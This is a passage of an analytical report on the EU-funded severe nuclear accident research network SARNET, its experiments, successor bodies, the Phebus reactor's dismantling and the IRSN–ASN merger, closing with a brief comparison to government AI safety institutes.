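The amounts below come from the project database of ENEA, Italy's energy research agency. ENEA's *SARNET* covers the first phase, and its *Dettagli progetto SARNET2* covers the second.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2004 to September 2008 | April 2009 to March 2013 |
| Total eligible cost | €24.3 million | €38.9 million |
| EU contribution | €6.28 million | €5.75 million |
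| EU share | 26% | 15% |

The partners therefore had to find about three-quarters of the cost of the first phase elsewhere, and 85 per cent of the second. The total probably rose because the second phase included experiments. EU payments to a single partner could be small. According to ENEA's accounts, its work in the second phase cost €451,000, of which the EU paid €45,715. That is about €11,400 a year, which would cover some travel and a few weeks of an engineer's time.

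About 250 researchers and 30 doctoral students took part in the second phase, together doing the work of 40 full-time staff, according to the network's own *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS. On average, each person spent about a seventh of their time on SARNET. The network was half the size of Phebus FP, which occupied about 80 people a year. Over four years, the total cost was roughly €240,000 per full-time year of work. This is well above a researcher's salary, so much of the money probably went into facilities and experiments.

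Published partner counts range from 41 to 52, mainly because they refer to different dates:

| Date | Partners |
|---|---|
| November 2003, in the proposal | 52 |
| April 2004 to November 2005 | 49 |
| 2007 to the end of the first phase | 51 |
| April 2009 | 41 |
| Autumn 2011 | 43 |
| March 2013 | 47 |

*Trends in Severe Accident Research in Europe*, a later retrospective by Van Dorsselaere, Brechignac and colleagues, gives a total of 52 organisations for the whole first phase, which may include some that joined late or left early. During the second phase, six organisations joined the 41 that had started it: two from Japan and one each from South Korea, India, Poland and the United Kingdom.

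The 49 partners at the launch were 18 research organisations, 11 private companies, ten universities, four electricity companies, and six safety authorities or technical support organisations. Micaelli described the network as a "halo" around about seven major partners, which supplied most of the experimental data and the accident code. He thought this structure made the network easier to manage than one in which every partner produced the same amount and shared it with all the others.

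### Choosing the questions

SARNET took its method for choosing research subjects from the EURSAFE project. In that project, twenty organisations listed every phenomenon that might occur in a severe accident, about 1,000 in all, and assessed how much each one mattered to safety and how well researchers understood it. New research was needed only on phenomena that were both important and poorly understood. There were 106 of these, according to *European expert network for the reduction of uncertainties in severe accident safety*, and the organisations grouped them into 21 research areas. They also proposed a network and a database to carry out the work, and SARNET later provided both.

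During the first phase, a group of SARNET experts repeated the exercise and identified about 20 issues to study from 2009. Six received high priority:

- cooling an overheated core or a bed of debris with water
- the attack of the melt on concrete, and ways to stop it
- the violent reaction when melt falls into water
- the mixing and burning of hydrogen in the containment
- the effect of air and other oxidising gases on the release, especially of ruthenium
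- the chemistry of iodine in the coolant circuit and the containment.

The work became more concentrated as a result. The first phase had ten research work packages, and the second had five.

The experts ranked the melt's attack on concrete as a high priority because it was important and poorly understood. If the melt breaks through the reactor vessel, the concrete floor is the last barrier between it and the ground. Recent tests had shown that the melt could erode the concrete faster sideways than downwards, and nobody knew why. In the second phase, the issue became a work package with 21 partners and four tasks. IRSN led the task on types of concrete, and the CEA ran a new series of melt experiments for it at Cadarache with money from SARNET and from France.

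The partners changed their priorities after the accident at Fukushima drew attention to the pools in which plants store used fuel. In early 2012 the network added a group on pools that lose their water. The group found that accident codes gave conflicting answers about whether air flow would cool the dry fuel. In some calculations it was enough, while in others cooling depended on how much air could get between the rods. The codes had been written for reactor cores, and the group advised caution in using their results for pools.

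The partners also gave lower priority to improving models of the burst of iodine that slightly damaged fuel can release into the coolant when a reactor shuts down or changes power. Some of this iodine could escape if a steam generator tube breaks, but after comparing data from French, British and Hungarian plants, the partners concluded that the risk was lower than expected.

Researchers who rank research subjects may favour the ones they want to work on. Two things limited this bias. The experts were to consider risk studies that estimate how likely different releases are, and an advisory committee represented the electricity companies and safety authorities that would use the results. The ranking could still be biased, but a subject needed some bearing on the safety of real plants to stay near the top.

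### Running the network

IRSN coordinated both phases. In the first, a governing board made the main decisions, and IRSN shared the technical coordination with the CEA, GRS (the German technical support organization), the Karlsruhe research centre and KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. In the second, a ten-member steering committee decided on strategy, and a management team made up of the coordinator and the work package leaders handled daily business. An assembly with one representative per partner met periodically and could discuss the steering committee's decisions, but only in a consultative role.

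This arrangement gave the large institutes most of the influence, which was reasonable, since they supplied most of the facilities. Micaelli, Haste and colleagues (2005) point out in *Overview of SARNET Deployment and Progress* that some partners specialised while a few covered a wide range of subjects. The Lithuanian Energy Institute (LEI), for example, worked on the accident code, debris cooling and the containment without needing a facility for each.

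The shared database, DATANET, was a set of linked databases built on software from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Partners could run their own part or use one hosted by the Centre, and they controlled who could see their data. This protected results that had commercial value or belonged to other programmes. By 2013, DATANET held data from 265 experiments in 43 facilities.

When the second phase ended, the CEA's part of the system was not yet working, so the system lacked the results of the CEA's melt experiments, which were among the most important tests in the programme. The delay shows the drawback of relying on each partner to maintain its own part.

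The network also trained people. In January 2011 about 100 students and young researchers from 20 countries attended a week-long course in Pisa. The advisory committee suggested a two-day course for managers and senior scientists, and 32 people attended it in Karlsruhe in 2012. After Fukushima, organisations around the world asked for another introductory week, which 58 people attended in London in April 2013. The partners also wrote a 700-page textbook.

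In the first phase, 33 researchers or students spent an average of three months at another partner. Most went from eastern Europe to laboratories in the west, many of them to learn the accident code. The second phase had 22 approved exchanges, averaging four months, with grants of up to €2,000 a month. The visitors came from a wider range of countries, and only two were there to learn the code. CORDIS attributes the change to the partners' growing experience and to the courses available by then. That is plausible, and it would mean that the eastern European partners had caught up, at least in their knowledge of the code.

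### ASTEC as a common store of knowledge

SARNET stored its findings mainly in ASTEC, the accident code that IRSN and GRS develop together, because experimental reports are easy to lose or ignore. A partner would analyse an experiment and propose a model, such as an equation for how fast iodine leaves irradiated paint. IRSN or GRS then programmed the model into ASTEC and released a new version to 27 partners, who tested it against further experiments and reported problems. Anyone who later used ASTEC to study a plant was also using the experiment's results, even if they had never read about it.

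By the end of the second phase, about 60 people from 30 partners had helped to test ASTEC. They compared its results with more than 50 experiments, including some of the Phebus tests, and used it to simulate more than 30 accidents in existing types of plant. Its results were satisfactory on most subjects. Its most important weakness was that it greatly underestimated hydrogen production when water reached a badly damaged core. Other codes that cover a whole accident did the same, because none had an adequate model. This matters because operators need to know whether adding water will produce a dangerous amount of hydrogen before it cools the core.

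At the start of SARNET, most European organisations used accident codes from the United States. ASTEC gave them an alternative with training, support and direct access to its developers. Users could also have it adapted to reactors that mattered to them. India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, for instance, sent an expert to IRSN to work on a version for reactors with horizontal fuel channels, and the Indian team wrote models of how the hot channels deform. In central Europe, analysts used ASTEC to show that proposed changes to Soviet-designed reactors would work.

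Partners depended on IRSN and GRS's decisions about the code's releases. The two institutes had planned to release version 2.1 in autumn 2010, but by the end of the network they expected to finish it at the end of 2014. They had decided to release major versions less often so that the code would simulate full-size plants more reliably. In the meantime, they added many of the planned features in smaller updates, but not the core models for boiling water reactors and Canadian-designed reactors. Partners who worked on those reactors, in Sweden and Romania among other countries, could simulate most of an accident but had to use rough assumptions for the collapse of the core.

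ASTEC became the common store of knowledge, but SARNET's members kept their other codes. Relying on a single code would also have spread its errors to everyone. When 16 partners calculated the last Phebus test, FPT3, they used eight codes. GRS maintained separate, more detailed codes for the core and the containment, and partners compared ASTEC's results with those of American codes for the same accidents.

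### Cooling a bed of debris

If operators recover a water supply after the fuel rods have collapsed, the water has to penetrate a hot bed of debris. Cooling one kilogram of steel from 730°C to the boiling point of water produces more than 200 litres of steam at atmospheric pressure. The rising steam impedes water coming from above, while water entering from below meets less resistance because it flows in the same direction as the steam.

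IRSN studied the second case in a new facility, PRELUDE. Researchers heated beds of 2 to 4 millimetre steel particles to as much as 730°C and injected water at the bottom. Sensors throughout the bed recorded when each point cooled, which gave the speed of the water front. At low injection rates the front rose evenly. At higher rates it advanced further in some places than in others, so a calculation that follows only the height of the water becomes inaccurate.

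At the University of Stuttgart, researchers used irregular particles of different sizes and also added water from the top. The water first trickled down slowly in narrow streaks. Once a streak reached the bottom, the rest of the bed cooled much faster because the streak fed it water from below.

The shape of the bed also affects how easily it cools. In the COOLOCE experiments, Finland's technical research centre VTT compared a cone-shaped heap with a flat-topped cylinder. A cone with the same base and volume is three times as tall, so more steam has to escape through its upper part. The cone was harder to cool, even though water could also enter through its sloping sides. The cylinder cooled best when water reached it from the sides as well as the top.

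These experiments used prepared beds, but in the QUENCH-17 test in Karlsruhe, researchers let a debris bed form by itself. They kept a bundle of imitation fuel rods in steam at up to about 1,480°C until half a metre of the cladding had turned completely into brittle oxide, then flooded it from below. The cladding broke, and the debris collected on the grids that hold the rods apart. The pieces were several centimetres long, much larger than the team had expected. Water flows more easily through the wide gaps between large pieces, so models based on fine debris may give overly pessimistic results for this stage of an accident.

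Together, the tests showed that water can cool even small debris, though more slowly than intact rods. They provide less evidence about whether adding water is safe, because PRELUDE used steel particles, which do not react with steam as zirconium does, and so could not measure the extra hydrogen. Another Karlsruhe test, QUENCH-16, showed how serious this reaction can be. The researchers exposed the cladding to air until the oxygen ran out and the metal began to react with nitrogen. When they added water, the cladding oxidised violently and the temperature rose instead of falling.

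An exercise based on Three Mile Island confirmed that this was the weak point. Eleven organisations used five codes to calculate three variants of the accident. Their results agreed until the core began to melt and change shape, and differed most when water arrived late. The differences came mainly from the models and less from the people using them.

### How the melt eats into concrete

Most early experiments on melt and concrete could not reveal sideways erosion, because only one surface, usually the floor, was concrete that the melt could erode. When American and French researchers built test pits with concrete walls as well, they found that the melt eroded limestone-rich concrete evenly in all directions, but eroded the walls more than the floor when the concrete was rich in silica.

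The CEA tried to find out why by changing one property of the concrete at a time. The two kinds differ in their chemistry, in how much gas they release and in how their gravel melts, and any of these could have been the cause. At the CEA's VULCANO facility in Cadarache, researchers poured a melt containing real uranium oxide into a small concrete pit and kept it hot with an electric coil.

In 2009 researchers used concrete made from limestone that had already lost its carbon dioxide. Once melted, it had the same composition as ordinary limestone concrete, yet the pit grew mainly sideways, so the composition of the melt could not explain the difference. They then tested siliceous concrete without coarse gravel. It hardly eroded, possibly because the fine material made the melt viscous, whereas intact gravel would not have mixed into it.

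In July 2012 the team tested whether a solid crust at the bottom of the pit protects the floor. They put metallic zirconium there because it heats up as it oxidises, which should keep a thick crust from forming. They then poured in 24 kilograms of melt at 2,180°C. This time the pit grew only downwards. The result supports the idea that a crust normally shields the floor, but the coil then heated the melt poorly and the erosion stopped early. Establishing the cause would require a repeat with steady heating.

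Ten partners used six codes to calculate two earlier VULCANO tests. For the silica-rich concrete, most calculations gave the right pit shape only if the code assumed in some form that the walls received more heat than the floor. Because this assumption does not explain the shape, a factor fitted to a pit a few tens of centimetres wide may not apply to one several metres wide.

In a real accident, the melt also contains steel, and the concrete floor contains steel bars. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology studied the effects of both in the MOCKA facility, using iron and a substitute for the oxide melt. The metal eroded plain concrete two to three times as far downwards as sideways, but eroded reinforced concrete almost evenly in both directions. Tests on plain concrete could therefore be misleading about where the melt will go in a power plant.

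The time operators have before the melt gets through the floor depends on whether the heavy metal sinks below the oxide, because a layer of metal at the bottom carries heat straight down. In ASTEC calculations for a typical accident, the melt took between two and six days to get through, depending only on the rule used to determine when the layers separate. For one common limestone concrete, the calculated time was more than eight days. A Belgian study by the engineering company Tractebel also found an abrupt change when the gas content of the concrete was raised from 5.5 to 7 per cent by weight, which was enough to keep the layers mixed and delay the breakthrough considerably. An emergency planner would need to know the composition of the plant's concrete floor before relying on any of these figures.

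### Burning hydrogen

A hydrogen flame can speed up as it passes obstacles, which stir the gas and enlarge the burning surface. A faster flame puts a greater load on the containment. Researchers from IRSN and France's national research centre measured this acceleration in a tube fitted with obstacles at the ENACCEF facility in Orléans. Partners from several countries then simulated the tests. Their codes matched the highest pressure and the flame's general acceleration, but they poorly described the slow flame just after ignition, and all of them underestimated the heat lost to the walls.

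A later round added helium and carbon dioxide to the gas to stand in for steam, which tends to slow a flame. The codes again predicted the peak pressure and the changes in flame speed, and this is better evidence than the earlier match because the partners made their first calculations blind.

Hydrogen can also burn when the reactor vessel fails under high pressure and sprays hot melt into the containment. Researchers in Karlsruhe ran eight tests of this in a 14 cubic metre test vessel and nine in a 221 cubic metre one. The pressure rise depended on how much hydrogen burned, not on the size of the test vessel. Phebus had no such check on the effect of its scale. A French reactor building has more than 200 times the volume of the larger Karlsruhe vessel, and the team had not studied in depth what happens when walls divide the space into rooms.

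The test results also varied widely. Between 46 and 100 per cent of the hydrogen burned, and between 42 and 71 per cent of the heat went into raising the pressure. The pressure rise would be 19 per cent of the theoretical maximum if both values were at their lowest, and 71 per cent if both were at their highest. An analyst therefore has to know how much hydrogen was in the building before the vessel failed, since this helps to determine how much of it burns.

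Until hydrogen ignites, its distribution depends on how steam and gas circulate in the building. Fourteen organisations calculated the same accident in a containment based on a German plant, specified precisely so that they would all describe the building the same way. Their results still differed, and the first round confirmed that much of the difference came from users' choices. The differences that remained in the second round revealed more about the models. The exercise was useful because it separated these two sources of error, which are usually mixed in studies of real plants.

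### Iodine and ruthenium

SARNET researchers spent much of their iodine work analysing the tests that followed Phebus. They also studied how iodine gas spreads through a building with several rooms, which Phebus could not show. GRS asked partners to calculate two tests in the German THAI vessel, which has internal walls that divide it into compartments. The partners submitted nine calculations for the first test and eight for the second.

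The tests suggest that a code that works for a single well-mixed vessel can be far wrong for a building with several rooms. In the first test, three calculations came close to the measured iodine in the upper part of the vessel, but calculated values for the lower compartment were typically 10 to 100 times too high. In the second test, no code gave satisfactory results for every compartment. The codes predicted humidity and condensation poorly, which affect where iodine settles, and they lacked good models of how iodine reacts with steel and washes off walls. Different users of the same code also got very different results.

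VTT also ran 13 experiments on iodine that had settled inside the coolant pipes. At around 400°C, reactions on the surface released a significant amount of the iodine as gas, which the researchers had not expected at that temperature. Most models of the circuit considered only reactions in the gas. If the surface reactions are as important in a plant, the deposits could keep supplying iodine gas after the main release from the fuel.

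The partners had to rely on smaller experiments to study ruthenium, because the Phebus test on air never took place. Researchers in Hungary and Finland heated ruthenium in oxidising gas and passed the vapour through a tube that grew cooler along its length. When the ruthenium reacted above about 1,230°C, most of it travelled as particles. At 1,000 to 1,100°C, a significant share came out as ruthenium tetroxide, a gas.

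At equilibrium, nearly all of the tetroxide in the cooling tube should have turned back into a solid, but it did not, apparently because the gas cooled too quickly. ASTEC matched one of the Hungarian tests reasonably well once the analysts assumed slow reactions. The most likely explanation of the iodine gas in Phebus is similar, so codes that assume equilibrium can underestimate the gaseous forms of both elements. In June 2012 the CEA ran its planned VERDON test on air with real fuel, a highly irradiated sample containing plutonium. Five partners collected the existing results on ruthenium in a data book and completed the first version in April 2013.

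### Did it integrate the research?

The people who ran SARNET judged it a success. *Sustainable Integration of EU Research in Severe Accident Phenomenology and Management* (2011) concluded that the first phase had reached most of its initial objectives. ASNR's *SARNET* calls the network "a real success", and Van Dorsselaere and colleagues write that it overcame initial scepticism. They cite 101 journal papers and 262 conference papers from the second phase, many by authors from several partners. The closing report also records increases in exchanges, ASTEC users and stored data.

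These judgements all come from people close to the network, including some at ASNR, which absorbed IRSN in 2025. The indicators also mostly measure activity. The number of ASTEC users, for example, shows that partners adopted the network's own code, but not that their safety studies improved. IRSN had a particular interest in this measure because it coordinated SARNET and owned the code jointly with GRS.

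The partners' own commitment of money and time is more convincing. They paid most of the costs, and organisations from India and Japan joined even though the programme existed mainly to coordinate European research. Most members of the group on concrete chose to keep meeting after the contract ended in 2013, when the network continued within the European association NUGENIA. Van Dorsselaere and colleagues conclude that research organisations need only a "minimal incentive" to work together. The EU's low share of the costs supports this, at least for institutes that already have staff and facilities to contribute.

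Organisations outside SARNET also showed some interest in its work. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, asked SARNET to review its technical report on Fukushima. At the network's 2012 conference in Cologne, 42 of the 157 participants came from non-member organisations.

It is harder to say how much research would have happened without SARNET. Many of the iodine tests, and the CEA's tests on irradiated fuel, belonged to the International Source Term Programme, which had its own partners and funding. Some of the work on melt falling into water came from an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project. SARNET helped interpret these experiments but deserves only part of the credit for them. Its influence is clearest in the joint calculations and in the tests on debris and concrete, where the partners set the priorities together before the work began.

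The number of meetings gives a rough estimate of the time spent on coordination, for which neither the closing report nor ENEA's entries give a separate figure. The concrete group met seven times. If each of its 21 partners sent one person to each meeting for three days, including travel, the meetings took about two person-years. Four groups of that size would have taken about eight, or 5 per cent of the 160 person-years in the second phase. Reports to the Commission and the coordinator's work would add to this.

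The cost was probably modest compared with that of repeating an experiment another institute had already done. But the network depended heavily on its coordinator. When IRSN ran short of staff, the comparison of the FPT3 calculations fell behind, and the 16 partners who had submitted their results in early 2012 didn't get the final report until after the contract had ended.

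## Keeping the data, the network and the expertise after the funding ended

The report on the FPT3 comparison was late, and Phebus FP had the same problem on a larger scale. The report on its last test came out in December 2010, the year the programme ended, and much of what analysts had learned from the earlier tests existed only in minutes and internal papers. The reactor had no more experiments to run, and IRSN stopped being a separate institute at the end of 2024.

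### The records of the tests

About 200 experts from 23 countries attended the closing seminar that IRSN and the JRC held in Aix-en-Provence in June 2012. According to Bottomley and colleagues, a scientific committee selected 20 of the 26 presentations for their technical content and breadth, and asked the speakers for full papers. These filled a 230-page special issue of *Annals of Nuclear Energy* in November 2013. The issue is a good introduction to the programme, but it is far too short to include the measurements from five tests and the calculations that dozens of groups made of them.

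The work of the Interpretation Circles, the voluntary expert groups, was more at risk. In 2008 the JRC summarised more than 15 years of analysis of the circuit and containment in FPT0 and FPT1, and listed every calculation the circuit circle had received. But it still feared that information in unpublished papers was not reaching governments and industry and might eventually be lost, so it began a series of consolidation reports. In the report on the circuit and containment, Jones and colleagues assessed how well the analysts had explained each result.

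Such a report preserves the reasons behind old decisions. For example, an engineer who finds the reaction between tellurium and the pipe wall switched off in an old Phebus calculation can learn why from the report. Jones and colleagues also mention that the specification for the international code comparison, ISP-46, changed some of the releases given in the 2001 final report on FPT1, mainly those of structural materials, so anyone relying on the final report alone would be using the older figures.

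However, the report covers only the first two tests and uses the later ones mainly for comparison. FPT2 and FPT3, in which steam ran short, need the same treatment at least as much, especially FPT3, which had a boron carbide control rod.

The JRC also has an entry on Phebus FP in its database of reactor safety experiments. The entry ends by describing the facility as dismantled, but French regulatory documents from 2026 show that this is wrong.

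### SARNET's place in NUGENIA

SARNET's successor, NUGENIA, was founded in November 2011, before SARNET's EU funding ended. It is a non-profit association under Belgian law that covers research on current reactors and the designs that follow them. It grew out of SARNET, together with an EU network on plant ageing and a working group of the European nuclear research platform SNETP. SARNET joined in mid-2013 as one of eight technical areas, still coordinated by IRSN, and took on two new subjects, emergency response and the environmental effects of an accident.

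Van Dorsselaere and colleagues write that members of the association can attend workshops, help rank research priorities, and run courses and a conference. They can also post a project idea on a shared platform and look for partners. If the association considers the proposal scientifically strong and the group of partners suitable, it gives the project a label. The label comes with no funding, so the partners have to apply for a grant, usually from Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, or use their own resources.

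By 2017 the members had started projects of both kinds:

| Project | Subject | Period | EU grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASSAM | Filters and other ways to reduce a release | 2013 to 2016 | Yes |
| CESAM | Improving ASTEC for accident management | April 2013 to March 2017 | Yes |
| SAFEST | Linking Europe's laboratories for molten fuel | Four years from mid-2014 | Yes |
| ALISA | Sharing large facilities in Europe and China | Four years from mid-2014 | Yes |
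| IVMR | Keeping the melt inside the reactor vessel | From mid-2015 | Yes |
| FASTNET | Tools for emergency centres | From October 2015 | Yes |
| CoreSOAR | Review of knowledge on core damage | Two years to June 2018 | No |
| QUESA | Cladding in a mixture of air and steam | Under way in 2017 | No |
| IPRESCA | How water pools filter a release | Just starting in 2017 | No |

The projects without a grant needed no major new equipment. In CoreSOAR, 11 partners updated a review last revised in 1995, which let them add later findings from Phebus and other large programmes. QUESA's six partners planned calculations for a test in an existing facility in Karlsruhe. IVMR, which had an EU grant, could use a new full-scale facility built by the Czech company UJV. Partners could apparently support reviews, calculations and tests in existing facilities with their own resources, though three projects are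 a small sample.

### What the later projects added

PASSAM studied the iodine gas that passes through venting filters, a problem that Phebus had made more pressing. Nine partners tested filters in small and medium-sized facilities. They confirmed the weaknesses of sand beds, but found that caesium iodide caught on the metal pre-filter caused no significant delayed release. A water scrubber followed by a bed of zeolite retained a significant share of the organic iodine. The partners also found that the scrubber water has to stay alkaline for a long time, or it releases iodine later.

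IVMR examined whether cooling the reactor vessel from outside with water can keep a molten core inside it. Studies of small Soviet-designed reactors in four countries agreed well. For reactors of 900 to 1,300 megawatts, the results depended on how each model arranged the metal and oxide layers in the melt. Models with changing layers gave a peak heat flow of more than 3 megawatts per square metre, while models with a uniform melt gave about 0.5. (The published figure is 500 megawatts, which must be a slip for kilowatts.) In many of the more realistic cases, even the average was well above 1 megawatt per square metre, enough to threaten the vessel. SARNET had found the same weakness in calculations of melt on concrete, where the number of days the floor would last depended on the assumed layering.

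CESAM's partners preserved expertise in a more practical form by writing generic ASTEC descriptions of every reactor type then operating in Europe, and of a spent fuel pool. A new user can adapt one of these to a particular plant and start from the developers' recommended settings. This should reduce the differences between users that were a problem in ISP-46 and SARNET's comparisons.

FASTNET was closest to IRSN's second aim for Phebus, to be better prepared for a crisis. Twenty partners set out to build a database of accident scenarios for Europe's main reactor types and planned two rounds of exercises. In the first, participants would estimate the release and compare their estimates with the database. In the second, they would work through the same accidents but concentrate on protecting the population.

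Despite this activity, the network's finances remained uncertain. In 2017, Van Dorsselaere and colleagues listed possible cuts in research funding among its main challenges. Members had submitted three more proposals to Euratom in October 2016. One of them, USTA, brought together more than 30 organisations to determine how accurately accident codes predict the release to the environment. Van Dorsselaere and colleagues wrote that no European project had yet applied a full uncertainty analysis to that question, 12 years after the last Phebus test.

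### The network in 2025 and 2026

NUGENIA became part of the SNETP association in 2019, according to ERMSAR 2024's *History of ERMSAR*. ERMSAR is the network's conference on severe accident research, which SARNET started in 2005. The members also kept updating the research priorities that a SARNET group published in 2014, as *ERMSAR-2022 conference “Severe accident research”* describes.

The latest Euratom project to support the network is SEAKNOT. As of April 2024, it planned to map the experimental facilities still operating in Europe, compare them with research needs, and link them in a new network called SAINET (SEAKNOT, 2024). It also planned to produce a new edition of SARNET's textbook and pay for exchanges of students and young researchers. The need for the map suggests that NUGENIA had not kept a complete record of Europe's facilities, though SARNET's purpose had been to coordinate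 their use.

The organisers scheduled the network's course on severe accidents for June 2025 in Jülich, Germany, followed by its first summer camp. The 12th ERMSAR conference took place in Madrid from 18 to 22 May 2026. NEA's *Reviewing advances in severe accident research* (2026) gives the attendance as 223 people from 84 organisations in 27 countries. That is about 40 per cent more than the 157 who attended the 2012 conference in Cologne, when SARNET still had its own EU contract.

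The community has therefore continued for more than 13 years after that contract ended. It still relies on EU money, since the Madrid conference was part of SEAKNOT. Attendance shows how many people remain interested, but not whether they have the facilities to run new experiments.

### A reactor waiting to be dismantled

IRSN failed to find enough funding for the STLOC tests, and no further programme followed in the Phebus reactor. The Autorité environnementale (2021), the French body that reviews environmental studies for projects of this kind, dates the decision to stop using the reactor to 2007. IRSN gives 2010, when the research programme ended, and ASN dates the final shutdown to 2017.

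In 2012 the CEA moved the driver core's fuel to a storage tank in the reactor building. It had intended to send the fuel to Marcoule, another of its sites, but the facility there was unavailable, so between 2017 and 2019 it moved the fuel to other installations at Cadarache. After that, another test would have required a new driver core as well as a new test bundle and circuit.

The CEA applied for permission to dismantle the reactor in February 2018, and the Autorité environnementale published its opinion on 21 July 2021. The CEA estimated the installation's radioactivity at the start of dismantling at about 9 trillion becquerels, or decays per second. The fuel in a single Phebus test had contained roughly 800 times as much. Dismantling would still produce about 1,900 tonnes of radioactive waste, most of it very slightly contaminated. Taking out the test cell and the internal parts of the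 reactor pool would remove 99 per cent of the installation's radioactivity. The CEA wants to clean the buildings enough to reuse them for ordinary industrial work or offices.

The Autorité environnementale mainly questioned the schedule. The CEA needed eight years for the building with the test circuit and another eight for the reactor building, but asked for 33 years in all:

| Part of the schedule | Years |
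|---|---|
| Surveillance before the work starts | 5 |
| Building with the test circuit | 8 |
| Reactor building | 8 |
| Margin for delays | 12 |

French law requires operators to dismantle a closed installation as quickly as possible on acceptable economic terms. The Autorité environnementale therefore asked the CEA to justify the 33 years, look for ways to come closer to 16, and give the total cost. By the end of 2019, the CEA had set aside €113.4 million for the installation, including an allowance for unforeseen problems.

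One reason for the long schedule is that the CEA has many other installations to dismantle. ASNR puts the usual time for a research reactor at around ten years in *Le démantèlement des installations nucléaires de base* (2026), but accepts that dismantling several at once can take the CEA much longer. The safety regulator, ASN, was also more lenient than the Autorité environnementale. Its commissioners found in *Avis no 2023-AV-0427 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 19 septembre 2023* (2023) that the schedule broadly met the legal requirement, and they supported the draft decree.

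The government issued the decree on 22 March 2024 and set the deadline at 2057. The CEA plans to start dismantling after the five years of surveillance, in 2029 at the earliest. ASN describes the facility as empty of all radioactive material since December 2021. This must refer to fuel and similar material, because the contaminated equipment is still there.

At the end of 2025, ASNR listed Phebus as permanently shut down, a different category from installations being dismantled. On 30 March 2026, ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-MRS-2026-019747* (2026) authorised a new way of managing combustible materials at Phebus and three other nuclear installations. Phebus was therefore still a licensed nuclear installation. The JRC's description is wrong for the facility as a whole, though it may refer to the test circuits, which technicians took apart after each test.

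With the reactor closed, nobody can repeat a Phebus test to settle a disputed measurement. Researchers now depend on the existing records and smaller experiments to answer questions such as why the steam generator tube caught only half the expected deposit. This makes the unpublished analysis from the Interpretation Circles more valuable than it was while the reactor could still run.

### The merger of IRSN and the regulator

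A law of 21 May 2024 merged IRSN with ASN, the regulator it advised, to form ASNR in January 2025. The merger ended the separate status IRSN had gained when it left the CEA in 2002. The law's title, as ASN (2024) cites it, links the reorganisation of nuclear safety to the "relance", or revival, of the French nuclear industry.

The title indicates the main argument for the merger. A country that plans to expand nuclear power will have more licensing decisions to make, and a single body can decide which cases its experts should examine first. Before the merger, ASN depended on a separate institute that had its own management and priorities and spent most of its budget on other work. The merger also puts researchers closer to the people who use their results.

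The same closeness is the main argument against it. When a separate institute advises the regulator, outsiders can compare the advice with the decision and ask why they differ. Inside one organisation, managers can settle such a disagreement before anyone outside hears of it. Research may also suffer if managers move experts to urgent licensing cases. Phebus took ten years from the first agreement to the final report on its first test, and a manager with a licensing deadline would have struggled to protect such a programme.

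The American experience suggests that a merged body can keep advice and decisions apart, without being split into two institutions, if it publishes both. The NRC has its own research office, whose director sent his conclusions about Phebus to the licensing office in a signed letter in 2000. Outsiders can still read the letter and see where the agency later changed its position, as it did about chemicals in the sump.

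Joint research with industry raises a further difficulty. EDF helped pay for Phebus, and CORDIS lists both EDF and the reactor builder AREVA among IRSN's partners in PASSAM. IRSN only advised on decisions about EDF's plants, whereas ASNR makes them. The NRC and the Swiss regulator also helped pay for Phebus, but neither licensed EDF's French reactors. If ASNR runs similar projects with EDF, it will need clear rules on who chooses the experiments and who may publish the results.

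Some criticism of the new authority has been about its leadership. In Gazette nucléaire's *Gazette 304*, Marc Denis and Monique Sené of GSIEN, an association critical of the nuclear industry, questioned the choice of the former head of Andra, France's radioactive waste agency, as ASNR's president. ASNR would have to assess Andra's application to build a deep repository for radioactive waste. The conflict of interest they object to could have arisen at ASN without any merger.

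Research has continued at ASNR. Its report on 2025 describes work on monitors that warn dismantling crews of radioactive particles in the air. Dust from dismantling sets off false alarms, and the researchers are combining experiments, simulations and AI methods to find out how the dust affects the readings. The STORM project's EPICUR test was scheduled for November 2025, almost a year after the merger. Both came too soon after the merger to show whether ASNR will commit money and staff to an experiment for a decade, as IRSN did with Phebus.

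## What government AI institutes can and cannot take from this model

By 2026, 13 countries and the European Union had bodies that study the risks of advanced AI models. Like IRSN before 2025, most of these bodies run tests, do research and advise the government. But IRSN advised a regulator whose approval every French reactor needed, and few AI institutes have such a regulator to advise.

### The institutes and their network

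The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget is £66 million a year, roughly a quarter of IRSN's in 2024, and it has more than 100 technical staff. They test leading models before and after release. For example, they measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. They also study how to keep AI systems under human control.

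Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. CAISI also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. It tests Chinese models as well as American ones, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in China in November 2025, was only modestly better than an earlier Chinese model.

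The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is unusual because it has regulatory powers, and developers must give it technical documentation. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the other institutes had stayed out of regulation to protect their technical focus and avoid political complications.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since founded institutes (listed in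 CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*) but are not members.

The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, for outside organisations that test models. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep records.

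Nobody appears to have published a comparison between government AI institutes and nuclear technical support organizations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the atomic bomb, arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency and nuclear power regulation, and none of the comparisons Hatz describes involves a body like IRSN. The closest published idea for a shared facility is a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five versions of this idea and finds no agreement on its purpose. The comparison below with Phebus and SARNET is therefore new, and other researchers have not yet tested it.

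### Companies control access to the models

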